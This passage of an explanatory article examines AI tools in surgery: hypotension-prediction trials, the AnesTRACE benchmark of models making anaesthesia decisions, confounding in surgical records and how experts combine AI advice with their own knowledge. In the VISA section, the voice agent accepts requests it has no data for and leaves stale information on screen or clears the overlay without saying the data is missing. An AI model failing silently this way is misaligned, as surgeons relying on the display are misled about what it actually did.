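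The first well-known trial was HYPE, in Amsterdam. Its protocol, *The use of a machine-learning algorithm that predicts hypotension during surgery*, describes a design in which every patient had the monitor, but staff covered it completely in the control group. Wijnberge and colleagues published the results in 2020. *The Use of the Hypotension Prediction Index Integrated in an Algorithm* (2021) reports a similar trial that Tsoumpa and colleagues ran in Greece. Maheshwari and colleagues ran a larger one in the United States. *Hemodynamic Management Guided by the Hypotension Prediction Index in Abdominal Surgery* reports the largest of the five trials below, which Ripollés-Melchor, Tomé-Roca and colleagues ran in 28 hospitals.

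| Trial | Patients | Low pressure with the index | Low pressure with usual care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wijnberge and colleagues, 2020 | 60 | 8 minutes (median) | 33 minutes (median) |
| Maheshwari and colleagues, 2020 | 214 | 0.14 mmHg (time-weighted) | 0.14 mmHg (time-weighted) |
| Tsoumpa and colleagues, 2021 | 99 | 0.16 mmHg (time-weighted) | 0.50 mmHg (time-weighted) |
| Habicher and colleagues, 2025 | 150 | Fewer and shorter episodes | More and longer episodes |
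| Ripollés-Melchor and colleagues, 2025 | About 900 | Not recorded | Not recorded |

The favourable trials are compatible with the criticism of the index. An alarm at an index of 85 prompts the anaesthetist to act when the pressure is in the low 70s, and in these trials it came with treatment rules. Acting earlier should reduce hypotension whether the prompt comes from 23 features of the wave or from the pressure alone. None of the five trials compared the index with a plain alarm at about 72 mmHg and the same treatment rules, so they can't show whether the index itself helps.

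The American trial may have failed because staff often didn't act on the alarms. *The Incidence of Perioperative Hypotension in Patients Undergoing Major Abdominal Surgery* lists short warnings, complicated treatment rules and anaesthetists ignoring the alert as possible reasons. Some anaesthetists may have been inattentive, but others may have been right to ignore the alarm because they knew the surgeon was about to release a clamp. The trial's overall result doesn't distinguish between these cases.

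Shortening episodes of low blood pressure has not yet clearly improved outcomes. In the lung surgery trial, 6.7% of patients in the index group had kidney injury, against 4.2% with usual care, but this difference could easily be chance. Ripollés-Melchor and colleagues found no significant difference in kidney injury or overall complications. However, they didn't record blood pressures or whether staff followed the rules, so the trial doesn't show whether preventing hypotension failed to help or the hospitals didn't prevent much of it.

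Pooling the trials doesn't settle the matter. *Predictive ability of hypotension prediction index and machine learning methods*, a 2024 meta-analysis of 12 studies, found that patients spent less time hypotensive with the index, but it also found signs that unfavourable studies had gone unpublished. *Effectiveness of the hypotension prediction index in non-cardiac surgeries* put the relative risk of kidney injury at 0.81, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.48 to 1.36, so the true effect could be anything from roughly halving the risk to raising it by about a third.

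Overtreatment is also a risk. Tsoumpa and colleagues found more high blood pressure in the index group, where patients also received a higher dose of a vasopressor relative to their weight. Edwards Lifesciences funded most of the 11 studies of the index in *Application of AI Models for Preventing Surgical Complications*, a 2026 review by Mevik, Woldaregay and colleagues, but it did not fund Tsoumpa's study. A registry lists the company's own randomised trial, *Hypotension Prediction Index (HPI) SMART-BP Trial*, as terminated after enrolling 407 patients.

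### AnesTRACE: giving models more of the patient's record

If one pressure wave gives a program too little information, the program could also receive the drug list, laboratory results and recent events. *AnesTRACE* (Huang, Gao and colleagues, September 2026) tested more than 30 AI models on decisions that anaesthetists face during surgery. The cases came from records of past operations, and 11 anaesthetists reviewed the questions and reference answers.

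The tests have three levels. At level 1, the model reads raw data, such as a heart ultrasound or a chart of vital signs, and answers questions about it. At level 2, it receives a written summary of the patient at one moment and has to assess the risks, diagnose the problem and recommend treatment. Level 3 follows one operation through several decisions. The model starts with the type of operation, the time and the recent vital signs, and has to request anything else it needs. After each answer, the test shows what happened next in the real operation.

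At level 3, the model can request:

- the patient's age, general health and other illnesses
- details of the operation, the patient's position and the anaesthetic
- current drugs and infusion rates
- the last treatment that the real team gave
- new test results
- its own earlier answers

It can also look up drug information, guidelines, a textbook and published research.

When researchers stopped one model, Qwen3.5-27B, from requesting facts about the patient, the share of its treatment decisions with a major or critical safety error rose from 32.5% to 54.3%. These errors include dangerous treatments, serious omissions and harmful delays.

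The table compares the rates of these errors at levels 2 and 3. The last column gives the time within which a model finished 95% of its level 3 answers. An anaesthetist working with the team set the target at 30 seconds.

| Model | Serious errors, single decision | Serious errors, several decisions | Response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.4% | 17.5% | 74 seconds |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.4% | 24.3% | 69 seconds |
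| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 14.8% | 19.2% | 14 seconds |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 13.5% | 38.5% | 101 seconds |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 28.6% | 32.5% | 34 seconds |

The models also did poorly on some of the raw data. GPT-6 Astra read values from charts correctly 91.5% of the time, but when it had to draw a box around a structure in a heart ultrasound, its boxes overlapped with the experts' by only 32%, which was still the best result of any model.

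At level 3, about half of the flaws in GPT-6 Astra's individual answers came from misjudging how serious the situation was, and nearly a quarter came from leaving out a necessary action. Only 1.8% were inappropriate treatments. Its failures over a whole operation usually came from making inconsistent decisions or failing to account for new evidence.

Models that gathered more facts did not always make better decisions. Baichuan-M2-32B, a medical model, obtained 96% of the patient facts on which the reference answers were based, yet 66.7% of its treatment decisions contained a serious error. GPT-6 Astra obtained only 62% of those facts and had the lowest error rate.

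Having to make several decisions explains only part of the rise in errors from level 2 to level 3. At level 2, the model gets a summary of the facts, while at level 3 it has to select which facts to request. The patient's course also follows what the real team did, so a model that recommended something else then has to manage the results of a treatment it didn't recommend. Another AI model did the grading, and its safety ratings had a correlation of 0.80 with the anaesthetists' at level 3 but only 0.51 at level 2, which makes the single-decision error rates less trustworthy.

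Even at level 3, the model can't query the surgeon about whether a hand is on a vein. It also can't get information on how much blood the hospital has, who is free to help, or what the patient wanted.

### What the team can do

The best treatment in theory may be one that the team can't carry out safely. Many surgeons who trained after laparoscopic surgery became standard have removed few gallbladders through a large incision. If one of them converts to open surgery, they may be doing an unfamiliar operation on an especially difficult patient, whereas an older colleague may know the operation well. For the younger surgeon, it could be safer to remove part of the gallbladder or to stop and call for help.

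The help available also varies by place and hour. In a large hospital on a Tuesday morning, a specialist in bile duct surgery may be operating next door, while in a small hospital at 2 on a Sunday morning, the nearest may be an hour's drive away. If the surgeon has already injured the main duct and nobody present has experience of repairing it, the usual advice is to place a drain and transfer the patient, because a failed repair makes the next one harder. A program that recommended immediate repair might be right for the large hospital but badly wrong for the small one.

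The same is true of equipment. To remove the gastric bypass patient's stone through the cystic duct, for example, the surgeon may need a very thin camera or a special wire basket, and somebody who has used one before. If the hospital has neither tool, the surgeon needs another plan.

The supply of matched blood can also limit the options. A surgeon might accept the risk of heavy bleeding if six matched units were waiting outside the room. But some patients have antibodies that make matching blood hard to find, and the blood bank may need hours to find it. The surgeon may then pack the area with swabs and come back another day.

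Time under anaesthetic matters for a similar reason. A clock can show how long the patient has been under, but not how well they are tolerating it. If the anaesthetist reports that the patient is getting cold and needs more and more vasopressor, the surgeon may do a ten-minute temporary repair instead of an hour-long one.

Hospital computers already hold some of this information, such as the blood bank's stock and the staff rota. Skill and fatigue are harder to record. A count of past operations doesn't show how well a surgeon operates on severely inflamed tissue, or how tired they are tonight. The video may not show who is operating, since a trainee and a supervisor can pass the instruments between them without anyone noting the time.

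Teamwork is largely absent from the recordings developers use to train surgical programs. In *Towards Actionable Surgical Team Dynamics*, De Luca, Longa and Passerini (2026) note that widely used sets of gallbladder surgery videos show the operation but not how the staff communicate and coordinate. They instead used footage from several room cameras, audio from three microphones and the robot's logs, all recorded while clinical staff did robotic knee replacements on a dummy. They added transcripts that show who was speaking, and had three people rate the teamwork in six-minute clips.

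A program trained on such recordings might learn to notice that a team was struggling. People in the room can also lack an overview. Nearly half the clips were rated only 1 or 2 on a scale from 0 to 6 for how well team members monitored one another and kept track of the situation.

### What the patient would accept losing

Two patients with the same tumour, surgeon and hospital may still need different operations because they want different things. Glioma surgery is a clear example. Gliomas are brain tumours that grow into the surrounding tissue without a clean edge, so the surgeon can almost always find more tumour to remove. Patients tend to live longer when the surgeon removes more, but they may also use the tissue at the edge to speak or move.

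One program, FastGlioma, can estimate within about ten seconds how much tumour a piece of tissue contains. The surgeon takes a small sample from the edge of the cavity, a laser microscope images it without the usual freezing and staining, and the program scores the image for the density of tumour cells.

Kondepudi, Pekmezci and colleagues (2024), in *Foundation models for fast, label-free detection of glioma infiltration*, tested FastGlioma on samples from 220 patients at several hospitals and reported an average AUC of 92.1%. In a direct comparison in 129 patients, it detected remaining tumour much better than scan-based navigation or a fluorescent dye. FastGlioma was a research tool when the paper appeared. The study measured how well it judged samples, not whether patients lived longer or kept more function when surgeons acted on the score.

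Even a correct score isn't enough to decide whether to remove tissue, because the surgeon must also consider what that part of the brain does. Suppose two samples correctly get the same high score. One comes from the front of the right frontal lobe, where the surgeon can often remove more tissue without an obvious loss of function. The other comes from the edge of a language area. To find out what the tissue there does, the surgeon can keep the patient awake, apply a weak current to the surface of the brain and ask the patient to name pictures. If the patient stops speaking whenever the current is on, the surgeon will usually leave the tissue alone.

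In many cases the test gives a less clear answer, and the decision then depends on what the patient values. A rough rule would be to remove the tissue if:

*G* > *p* × *L*

*G* is the extra life the patient can expect from removing the tissue, *p* is the chance that removing it causes a lasting loss of language, and *L* is how much life she would give up to avoid that loss. The surgeon should remove the tissue if *G* is greater than *p* × *L*. Suppose *G* is three months and *p* is 10%. If the patient would give up a year to keep her language, *p* × *L* is 1.2 months, so the surgeon should remove the tissue. If she would give up four years, *p* × *L* is 4.8 months, so the surgeon should leave the tissue in place.

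No surgeon has such exact numbers, and few patients could put a figure on *L*. But the example shows that even a perfect tissue classifier and a perfect estimate of the risk to language would not be enough to choose between the two operations. An interpreter may care more about finding words than about a weak left hand, while a violinist may care more about the hand. A patient whose child is getting married in four months may refuse any risk of a long recovery, and another may want to live as long as possible in whatever condition.

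The surgeon learns these things before the operation, when the surgeon and patient discuss the risks and the patient consents. Consent also sets firm limits. If a patient has refused a blood transfusion, for example, the surgeon can't use a plan that relies on one, however good its average results.

During the operation, it is usually too late to ask the patient what they want. A patient under general anaesthetic can't answer, and one who is awake for language testing is often tired, frightened and partly sedated, which makes it hard to reconsider a decision. The surgeon then has to work out what the patient would have wanted from a conversation that may have taken place weeks earlier and may not have covered this exact problem. Surgeons can get this wrong, particularly if they did most of the talking in that conversation.

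## Can more data supply the missing information?

The gap between surgeon and software may well be temporary. Surgeons learn nearly everything they know about an operation by seeing, hearing or touching, or from records and conversations, and hospitals could in principle capture most of this. Cameras and microphones can cover the room, robots log their movements, some instruments measure force, and monitors already store vital signs. A program that received all of this would have more information than any one person in the room.

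A model may also be able to infer an unrecorded fact if it leaves traces. For example, a patient on blood thinners may ooze for longer from small cuts. Similarly, if the record of the woman with the gastric bypass wrongly listed a sleeve gastrectomy but the surgeon pointed the camera at her stomach, the video might show bowel joined to a small pouch. A program that compared the video with the record could detect the conflict, perhaps before a busy surgeon did.

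A program could also learn how tissue feels from the surgeon's movements, without a force sensor. If an experienced surgeon stops cutting and starts gently pushing the tissue apart, for example, the tissue probably feels stuck. However, the program would be learning what the surgeon had already felt and acted on. If the surgeon had misjudged the tissue, the program would probably make the same mistake.

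### Systems that join several sources

Researchers have started to make the recordings that such programs need. *MM-OR* (2025) is the dataset of simulated knee replacements that De Luca and colleagues used to study teamwork. It has 17 full recordings, each about 90 minutes long, and 22 other clips. Sound can help detect actions such as hammering where the cameras have a poor view. But the patient is a dummy, so the recordings include no bleeding or medical history.

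*Specialized Foundation Models for Intelligent Operating Rooms* (2025) combines MM-OR with three other datasets to test how well models answer questions about the operating room. Two of the four come from real operating rooms, and one of these includes video and eye movements from surgeons wearing head cameras. The two real datasets together supply about 16,000 moments, compared with nearly 93,000 from the simulated knee replacements.

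Some groups are working around the lack of access to commercial robots' data. *MiDAS* (2026) tracks the surgeon's hands and feet with separate sensors, and reports that these signals are close enough to the robot's own that they can be used to recognise what the surgeon is doing.

In *Egosurg*, Zhang, Seenivasan and colleagues (2025) used four wall-mounted stereo cameras to reconstruct what a person standing anywhere in the room could have seen during four real robotic lung procedures. The reconstructions could help an investigator work out whether a nurse had a clear view of a monitor. Each moment takes about two minutes to reconstruct, so the method suits reviews after surgery, not live advice. A generative image model helps fill gaps in the camera coverage, so fine details may look plausible but be wrong.

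Work on combining written records is further along. *A Domain-Structured Ensemble Framework for Perioperative Outcome Prediction* (2026) uses data on patients' health, surgery and anaesthetics from a statewide exchange in Indiana to predict delirium after an operation. But it used past records, not a live link to the operating room.

None of these projects combines surgical video with the patient's full history and later outcome. Alghoul and colleagues found that privacy rules, the work of labelling and the lack of standard video collections often hold back programs for use during surgery more than limited computing power does.

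### VISA: fetching the record by voice

*Voice-Interactive Surgical Agent for Multimodal Patient Data Control* (Park, Gu and colleagues, 2025) presents VISA, a system designed to show surgeons existing patient records during robotic surgery, when their hands and eyes are busy at the console. The surgeon says "davinci" and then makes a request. VISA can show items from the patient's record, scroll through CT slices, or display and rotate a 3D model of the lungs. It places the result over the surgical video.

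One program turns the speech into text. A language model, Gemma 3, then corrects the text, chooses which tool should handle the request and sets details such as which slice to show. The correction matters because the speech program often transcribed "CT" as "city".

The researchers tested VISA with 240 commands on recorded data from one patient who had had robotic lung surgery. They counted success in three ways:

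| What counted as success | Commands |
|---|---|
| Every stage was right the first time | 65.8% |
| The final result was right at the first attempt, even if an early stage had made a mistake | 89.2% |
| The final result was right, with up to three failed attempts allowed | 95.8% |

In a separate test, VISA missed the word "davinci" in 34 of 300 attempts. The researchers also tried 15 requests that it couldn't handle, and it wrongly accepted three: whether the patient's vital signs were stable, what the current carbon dioxide pressure was, and how long ago the team had sent a tissue sample to the laboratory. VISA had no data on any of these, but it either left earlier information on the screen or removed the overlay, without notifying the user that the data was missing.

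A system can fetch a record without using it in a recommendation. VISA might show the word "bypass" beside the X-ray, but a separate program that had recommended leaving the stone would still recommend that. Even so, fetching may be safer for now, because the surgeon can judge whether the record is correct and whether it matters.

### Estimating difficulty from video

Records often omit how hard the operation was. For gallbladder removal, surgeons can use the Parkland scale, which runs from 1 (a normal gallbladder) to 5 (a gallbladder that is perforated, partly dead or completely hidden by scar tissue). They usually assign the grade when they first see the gallbladder.

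Anastasiou, Barbarisi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from single timestamps*, built a program, STC-Net, that estimates this grade from a full video. It works in three steps:

1. It takes one frame per second and converts each into numbers that summarise its content.
2. It scores each frame by how likely it is to show the moment when a person would have graded the gallbladder.
3. It predicts the grade from a stretch of video around the frame with the highest score.

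The team used 1,859 videos from 30 institutions and kept 190 for testing. STC-Net gave the right grade 60.2% of the time and was wrong by half a grade on average. When the researchers instead gave a similar program a 20-second clip of the right moment, it scored 61.6%. Most of the errors therefore come from judging the inflammation, not from finding the right moment.

The reference grades also came from people watching the same videos, so they don't include anything the surgeon felt. One hospital already routinely uses a commercial platform from Theator to grade gallbladders automatically. *AI-based computer vision as an adjunct tool for CVS documentation* reports F1 scores above 0.9 for these grades, but the data behind those scores are unpublished.

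### Why past operations can teach the wrong lesson

To recommend an action, a program has to learn which action leads to better results. Past operations are the obvious source, but surgeons chose their actions partly because of facts that nobody recorded. When such a fact also affects the result, it causes confounding, a false link between the treatment and the result.

In this invented example, a program learns from the records of 1,000 gallbladder removals. Of these, 800 were easy and 200 were hard, but the records don't show which. Surgeons switched to open surgery in 40 of the easy operations and 150 of the hard ones, and finished the rest through small incisions (keyhole surgery).

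| | Keyhole operations | Keyhole complications | Converted operations | Complications after conversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 760 | 15.2 (2%) | 40 | 1.6 (4%) |
| Hard | 50 | 15.0 (30%) | 150 | 22.5 (15%) |
| All | 810 | 30.2 (3.7%) | 190 | 24.1 (12.7%) |

The program receives only the bottom row, where conversion appears to more than triple the risk, so it advises against converting. But in hard operations, conversion halves the risk. The bottom row is misleading because most conversions were in hard operations and most keyhole operations were easy.

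If surgeons followed the program's advice and never converted to open surgery, they would have about 76 complications per 1,000 operations. They had about 54 when they used their own judgement, and would have 46 if they converted all the hard operations and none of the easy ones. Adding another million operations of the same sort would only increase the program's statistical confidence in the wrong answer. A program that copied the surgeons' most common choice would do no better, because without data on each operation's difficulty it would recommend keyhole surgery every time.

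In reality, conversion to open surgery is much rarer, and its benefit is uncertain. *Predictive factors of surgical difficulty in laparoscopic cholecystectomy in a secondary hospital* describes 697 operations. Of these, 41.4% were difficult, but surgeons converted only eight. *A systematic review on laparoscopic subtotal cholecystectomy for difficult gallbladders* warns that conversion may raise the risk of bile duct injury.

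### Confounding in real records

Blood transfusion is a well-studied case. *Generating real-world evidence compatible with evidence from randomized controlled trials* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) studied 6,141 patients aged 60 or over who had general surgery at four Chinese hospitals. The odds of death or complications were 2.68 times as high for patients who received blood as for those who did not. They were still 2.24 times as high after the researchers matched patients who received blood with similar patients who received none.

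But in 48 randomised trials that Yu and colleagues cite, a policy of giving less blood cut the need for transfusion by 41% and made almost no difference to deaths. If transfusion were as harmful as it appears in the hospital records, the policy would probably have reduced deaths.

The matching may have failed because it was too coarse. It accounted only for whether a patient had lost at least 500 mL of blood, so it could pair a patient who lost 600 mL with one who lost three litres. The researchers then excluded patients with heavy bleeding and kept only those whose haemoglobin was in a range where doctors reasonably disagree about transfusion. After matching, the odds ratio fell to 0.66, so transfusion no longer appeared harmful. With only 164 patients, however, the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.23 to 1.89, so this doesn't prove that transfusion is safe.

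Records of surgeons' choices about difficult gallbladders have a similar problem. Ramírez-Giraldo, Conde Monroy and colleagues (2024), in *Subtotal laparoscopic cholecystectomy versus conversion to open as a bailout procedure*, compared 452 conversions to open surgery with 223 operations in which the surgeon continued through the small incisions and removed only part of the gallbladder. Bile duct injuries occurred in 3.98% of the conversions and 0.44% of the partial removals.

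A program trained on these figures would advise against conversion. It might be right, but the surgeons chose the method themselves, and the groups differed in other ways:

- Earlier surgery on the upper abdomen was more common among the converted patients (14% against 8%).
- Surgeons with at least five years' experience converted in 73% of their cases, and newer surgeons in 27%.
- Conversion became less common between 2014 and 2022, so more of its results come from the earlier years.

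A simple record of whether the operation was difficult would hardly help here, because 98% of the operations were.

### Recording difficulty

Hospitals can still do much more to record difficulty. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) graded 261 operations afterwards from video in *Can the parkland grading scale predict the difficulty of laparoscopic cholecystectomy?* A hospital that has kept its videos can therefore recover some of the information it didn't record at the time.

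In a study in Nepal, *Utility of the Parkland Grading Scale to determine intraoperative challenges*, the surgeon gave the Parkland grade at the first view and rated the overall difficulty at the end of the operation. The later rating is less suitable for comparing treatments, because a complication can make an operation seem difficult.

The grade also has to be accurate. Suppose a program in the invented example labels each operation easy or hard and is equally accurate for both. The table shows the complication rates for the operations it labels hard.

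| Labels that are correct | Keyhole | Converted |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 30.0% | 15.0% |
| 95% | 17.6% | 14.8% |
| 90% | 12.4% | 14.7% |
| 80% | 7.8% | 14.3% |

At 90% accuracy, conversion still looks harmful. The program labels 76 easy keyhole operations as hard, more than the 45 hard ones it labels correctly. In this example, the labels have to be about 93% accurate before conversion looks beneficial. STC-Net would score higher than 60% if it only had to separate easy from hard, but even a fairly good estimate of difficulty may not remove most of the confounding.

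Difficulty is also only one of the factors that affect results. *AI for Quality Assurance in the Operating Room* (2026) lists technical skill, judgement, teamwork and equipment among the others.

### Finding or estimating hidden factors

Information that only the surgeon has is a likely source of confounding, because a factor missing from the records can influence the choice of treatment only if the person choosing has some access to it. In *Confounder Detection via Treatment Intent*, Plečko, Okanović and colleagues (2026) therefore propose asking clinicians why two patients who look alike in the records received different treatments. For gallbladder removal, researchers could show a surgeon two operations with the same recorded details and ask why the surgeon converted only one to open surgery.

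They tried part of this idea on intensive care records, in which mechanical ventilation appears to increase deaths even after adjustment for recorded signs of illness. They used a language model to predict ventilation from the doctors' notes, without questioning any doctors, and deleted one condition at a time to see which deletions changed the prediction. Of the 20 conditions that came up most often, they judged 17, including pneumonia and fluid around the lungs, to be highly plausible causes of confounding.

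Adjusting for the plausible conditions did not remove the apparent harm. Plečko and colleagues suspect this is because even important conditions appear in the notes of only a minority of patients. Asking doctors directly might work better, though doctors can't always explain what made them act.

Other researchers estimate the hidden factors from patients' outcomes. *Observing the unobserved confounding through its effects* (Stoumpou, Bertsimas and colleagues, 2026) compares each cancer patient with others who had similar records and the same treatment but did better or worse. It uses the difference in survival as a score for all unrecorded factors, then balances this score between the treatment groups. In three sets of hospital records, the method brought the results closer to those of randomised trials in all nine comparisons.

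This method is promising but needs more testing. The score depends heavily on whether the patient died or relapsed, so balancing it may also make the two groups' outcomes more alike. If a trial found a small effect, this alone could bring an estimate closer to the trial's result. The method also can't score the patient on the operating table, whose outcome hasn't happened yet. At best, it can improve the average evidence behind a recommendation.

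More advanced software still needs the missing facts. *Causal Machine Learning for Surgical Interventions* (2025) describes a model that estimates how the effects of spinal surgery differ between patients, but such a model can adjust only for what is in its data. *Causal Inference with Video Features as Treatments* (2026) offers a way to adjust for confounding factors that a program learns from video, but the method assumes that the video contains those factors. A video might show inflammation, but it would not show that a patient had refused open surgery.

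### How strong would a hidden factor have to be?

Researchers can also calculate how strong a hidden factor would have to be to explain away a result. A common measure is the E-value, which VanderWeele and Ding introduced in 2017. For a risk ratio *RR* above 1, it is:

*E* = *RR* + √[*RR* × (*RR* − 1)]

In the invented example, the risk after conversion is 3.4 times the risk after keyhole surgery, so *E* is about 6.3. To explain the whole difference, a hidden factor would need a risk ratio of at least about 6.3 with both conversion and complications. If its link with one were weaker, its link with the other would have to be stronger.

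Difficulty easily passes this test. Hard operations make up 79% of conversions but only 6% of keyhole operations, a ratio of about 13, and difficulty raises the risk of complications in keyhole surgery 15-fold. A program without data on difficulty could calculate the 6.3, but someone who knows surgery would have to point out that a factor this strong exists.

A high E-value can also be falsely reassuring. The randomised trials suggest that a hidden factor could plausibly explain the harm in the matched transfusion result, even though its E-value of roughly 3.9 might make that seem unlikely.

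### Randomised comparison

Random assignment deals with confounding more reliably, because the surgeon's private reasons no longer determine who gets which treatment. A trial would need about 120 patients in each group to detect a fall in complications from 30% to 15% at the usual significance level and power. The hospital in Ramírez-Giraldo and colleagues' study had 675 suitable patients in nine years, so it would need a little over three years to fill such a trial even if every patient took part.

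But surgeons can't ethically assign a patient at random to an option they believe is clearly worse, so a trial would have to concentrate on cases where they are unsure, and its result might not apply to the rest. It would also measure the average result across the surgeons who took part, some of whom may be much better at open surgery than others. And an operation involves dozens of decisions, too many to test each one in a trial.

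### What someone has to ask each time

Better record-keeping alone would supply some of the missing information, and some would take a lot of money or time to get. The patient's aims are different, because they can change with each case and only the patient can state them.

| Why it is missing | Example | What would supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody collected it | Difficulty of the gallbladder at first view | A grade entered before the surgeon decides what to do |
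| Nobody connected it | An earlier gastric bypass | A link to the record, if the record is correct |
| It is costly to collect | Position of the brain after it has shifted | A new scan during surgery |
| It is costly to collect | Whether conversion helps in hard cases | A randomised trial |
| It depends on the patient's aims | How much risk to language she would accept | A conversation with her |

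More data should steadily reduce the gaps in the first four rows, though at different speeds. For the last row, a model could use a patient's age, job and family to predict what she would probably choose. The prediction might be right more often than a surgeon's guess, and it could be useful if the team had no other evidence. But it would be based on what similar people want, and she may want something else. She also has the right to refuse an operation that most people like her would accept.

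A stored answer may not cover the choice that arises during surgery either. Before the operation, software could list the choices most likely to come up so that the surgeon can ask the patient about them.

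## When does the surgeon's extra knowledge improve the decision?

Information that the program never received improves a decision only if it leads the surgeon to choose differently and the new choice is better on average. A surgeon can have plenty of such information and still do best to follow the program's advice. In the earlier example, knowing about the woman's gastric bypass improves the decision because the bypass makes leaving the stone for later a poor plan, when it would otherwise be a sound one. The surgeon also knows her eye colour and the program does not, but eye colour gives no reason to change the plan.

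Let *X* be the inputs the program receives, *U* the information only the surgeon has, and *Y* the outcome, such as whether a cut injures a duct. At best, the program can estimate *P*(*Y* | *X*), the probability of the outcome given its inputs. The surgeon could in principle use *P*(*Y* | *X*, *U*), which also takes *U* into account. *U* helps only if the two probabilities differ enough to change which action has the lowest expected loss. An action's expected loss is the harm of each possible result times its probability, added up over all the results.

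Suppose a bile duct injury counts as 100 units of harm, and an X-ray of the ducts always prevents it but causes 5 units of harm through delay and radiation. The X-ray is then worthwhile if the risk of injury is above 5%. If the surgeon learns something relevant that raises the risk from 1% to 4%, the surgeon should still operate without the X-ray, but a fact that raises the risk from 4% to 6% should change that decision.

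Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, define the value of extra information as the fall in expected loss that it makes possible. They apply this to AI advice given to a human expert, but the same formula measures what a surgeon can add to a program:

*v*(*U* | *X*) = (lowest expected loss using *X*) − (lowest expected loss using *X* and *U*)

This value can't be negative, because an ideal decision-maker could always ignore *U*. Real people sometimes decide worse with more information because they use it badly. Amin and colleagues treat this as a separate penalty, and in their model AI advice does harm when the penalty is larger than the value of the advice. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) offers a similar measure of what AI predictions could add to human decisions and what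 human decisions could add to AI predictions.

Two sources of evidence can be worth more together than the sum of their separate values. Amin and colleagues give the example of a very rare disease that doctors treat only if the patient's probability of having it is above a certain level. If the doctor and the AI have different evidence, either one's evidence alone may not raise the probability to that level, but the combined evidence might.

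### How far to trust a "safe" marking

In this invented example, a program examines the spot where the surgeon plans to cut and marks it as safe or dangerous. A spot is dangerous if a cut there would injure a duct. The program has a sensitivity of 0.90, so it misses one dangerous spot in ten, and a specificity of 0.95. If *p* is the risk before the program gives its output, the risk after it marks the spot as safe is:

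*p* × (1 − sensitivity) / [*p* × (1 − sensitivity) + (1 − *p*) × specificity]

The table applies this to 1,000 operations of each kind.

| Situation | Starting risk | Spots marked safe | Of these, dangerous | Risk after "safe" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary patient | 2% | 933 | 2 | 0.2% |
| History and touch suggest danger | 20% | 780 | 20 | 2.6% |
| The same, and inflammation cuts sensitivity to 0.60 and specificity to 0.90 | 20% | 800 | 80 | 10% |

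The program's output is the same in all three rows, but the risk in the last is nearly 50 times the risk in the first. The surgeon's knowledge changes the starting risk between the first and second rows, and how far the output can be trusted between the second and third. A "safe" marking divides the odds of danger by 9.5 in the first two rows, but by only 2.25 in the third.

How often a warning is correct also depends on context. A "danger" marking would be right 27% of the time for ordinary patients, 82% in the second row and 60% in the third.

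A surgeon who takes an X-ray whenever the risk is above 5% would take one after a "safe" marking only in the third row. In the second row, the patient's history and what the surgeon feels by touch raise the estimated risk 12-fold, but it is still not above 5%, so the surgeon should continue without an X-ray.

We can use the same numbers to calculate how much the surgeon's knowledge helps. Suppose that out of 10,000 patients, 9,000 are like the first row and 1,000 are like the third. The program marks the spot as safe in about 9,200 of them, and 98 of those spots are dangerous. A surgeon who couldn't tell the two groups apart would see an average risk of 1.1%, skip the X-ray and cause 98 injuries, or 9,800 units of harm. A surgeon who could tell them apart would X-ray the 800 inflamed patients with a "safe" marking, which counts as 4,000 units of harm, and cause 18 injuries among the rest,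 for a total of 5,800 units. The knowledge therefore reduces total harm by 4,000 units, the equivalent of 40 injuries.

The sensitivity of 0.60 is the weak point in practice, because many developers left inflamed gallbladders out of their tests. A surgeon who suspects that the program is less accurate on such tissue usually can't find out how much less. If its markings on inflamed tissue were no better than chance, a "safe" marking would leave the risk at 20%.

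### A second look at the same image

The calculation above reasonably used history and touch to set the starting risk, because the program received neither. Treating the surgeon's own reading of the screen the same way would be a mistake.

In the second row, 20 of the 780 spots marked safe are dangerous. Suppose a surgeon who is exactly as accurate as the program judges the same spots from the same images. If the surgeon's mistakes were unrelated to the program's, the surgeon would miss only two of those 20, and the risk that a spot both judged safe is dangerous would fall to about 0.3%. If the surgeon made exactly the same mistakes as the program, the surgeon would miss all 20 and the risk would still be 2.6%.

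The surgeon and the program probably share some errors but not all. The surgeon may notice a clue that the program missed, but a duct under fat is invisible to both, and the visual illusion behind many bile duct injuries can mislead both. Their agreement feels like confirmation even when both are wrong.

### When radiologists received AI help and patient history

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) tested how well experts combine an AI program's reading of an image with their own. In the study, 227 radiologists read chest X-rays from a set of 324 past patients. They read some X-rays with no other information, some with the program's estimates of disease, some with the patient's history, and some with both. The history included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The program's only input was the X-ray.

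Five experienced chest radiologists provided the reference labels. The researchers measured how far each participant's estimated probability of disease was from the label. The history reduced this distance by 4.0%. AI help made no significant difference on average, even though the program was more accurate than 78% of the participating radiologists.

The program influenced the radiologists, bringing their estimates 18.3% closer to its own. They did better with its help when it was confident that disease was absent and worse when its estimate was uncertain, and these effects roughly cancelled out. An ideal combination of the radiologists' and the program's estimates would have had an AUC of 0.88, against 0.85 for the program alone, so the radiologists had useful information to add but didn't combine it well with the program's estimates.

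Agarwal and colleagues fitted several models of how the radiologists revised their estimates. In the best-fitting model, the radiologists gave the program's evidence too little weight and treated it as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray.

The second mistake can push an estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose 10% of patients have a certain condition, and a faint shadow on the X-ray leads both the radiologist and the program to put the probability at 30%. The radiologist's estimate should stay at about 30%, because the program's figure is based on the same shadow. If the radiologist gives that figure full weight as new evidence because it is above 10%, the estimate rises to 62%. With the weights that Agarwal and colleagues estimated, it would rise to about 40%. The radiologists in the experiment did raise their estimates on average when the program's figure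 was between 20% and 60%, whereas an ideal reader would have lowered them.

The benefit of the history is less certain than it looks because the five experts who set the labels had also seen it. Participants who read it would tend to agree with them more, even in cases where it misled everyone. The effect was also small. Still, the result supports the idea that an expert gains more from information the program lacks than from a second opinion on what the expert has already seen.

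Amin and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in theory. They model how much of the AI's information the human already has, and assume that people count the shared part twice. With little overlap, AI advice helps despite this mistake. With moderate overlap, advice from a weak system makes decisions worse, and only a strong system helps. With large overlap, the person is better off without the advice, and a good enough system would do better alone.

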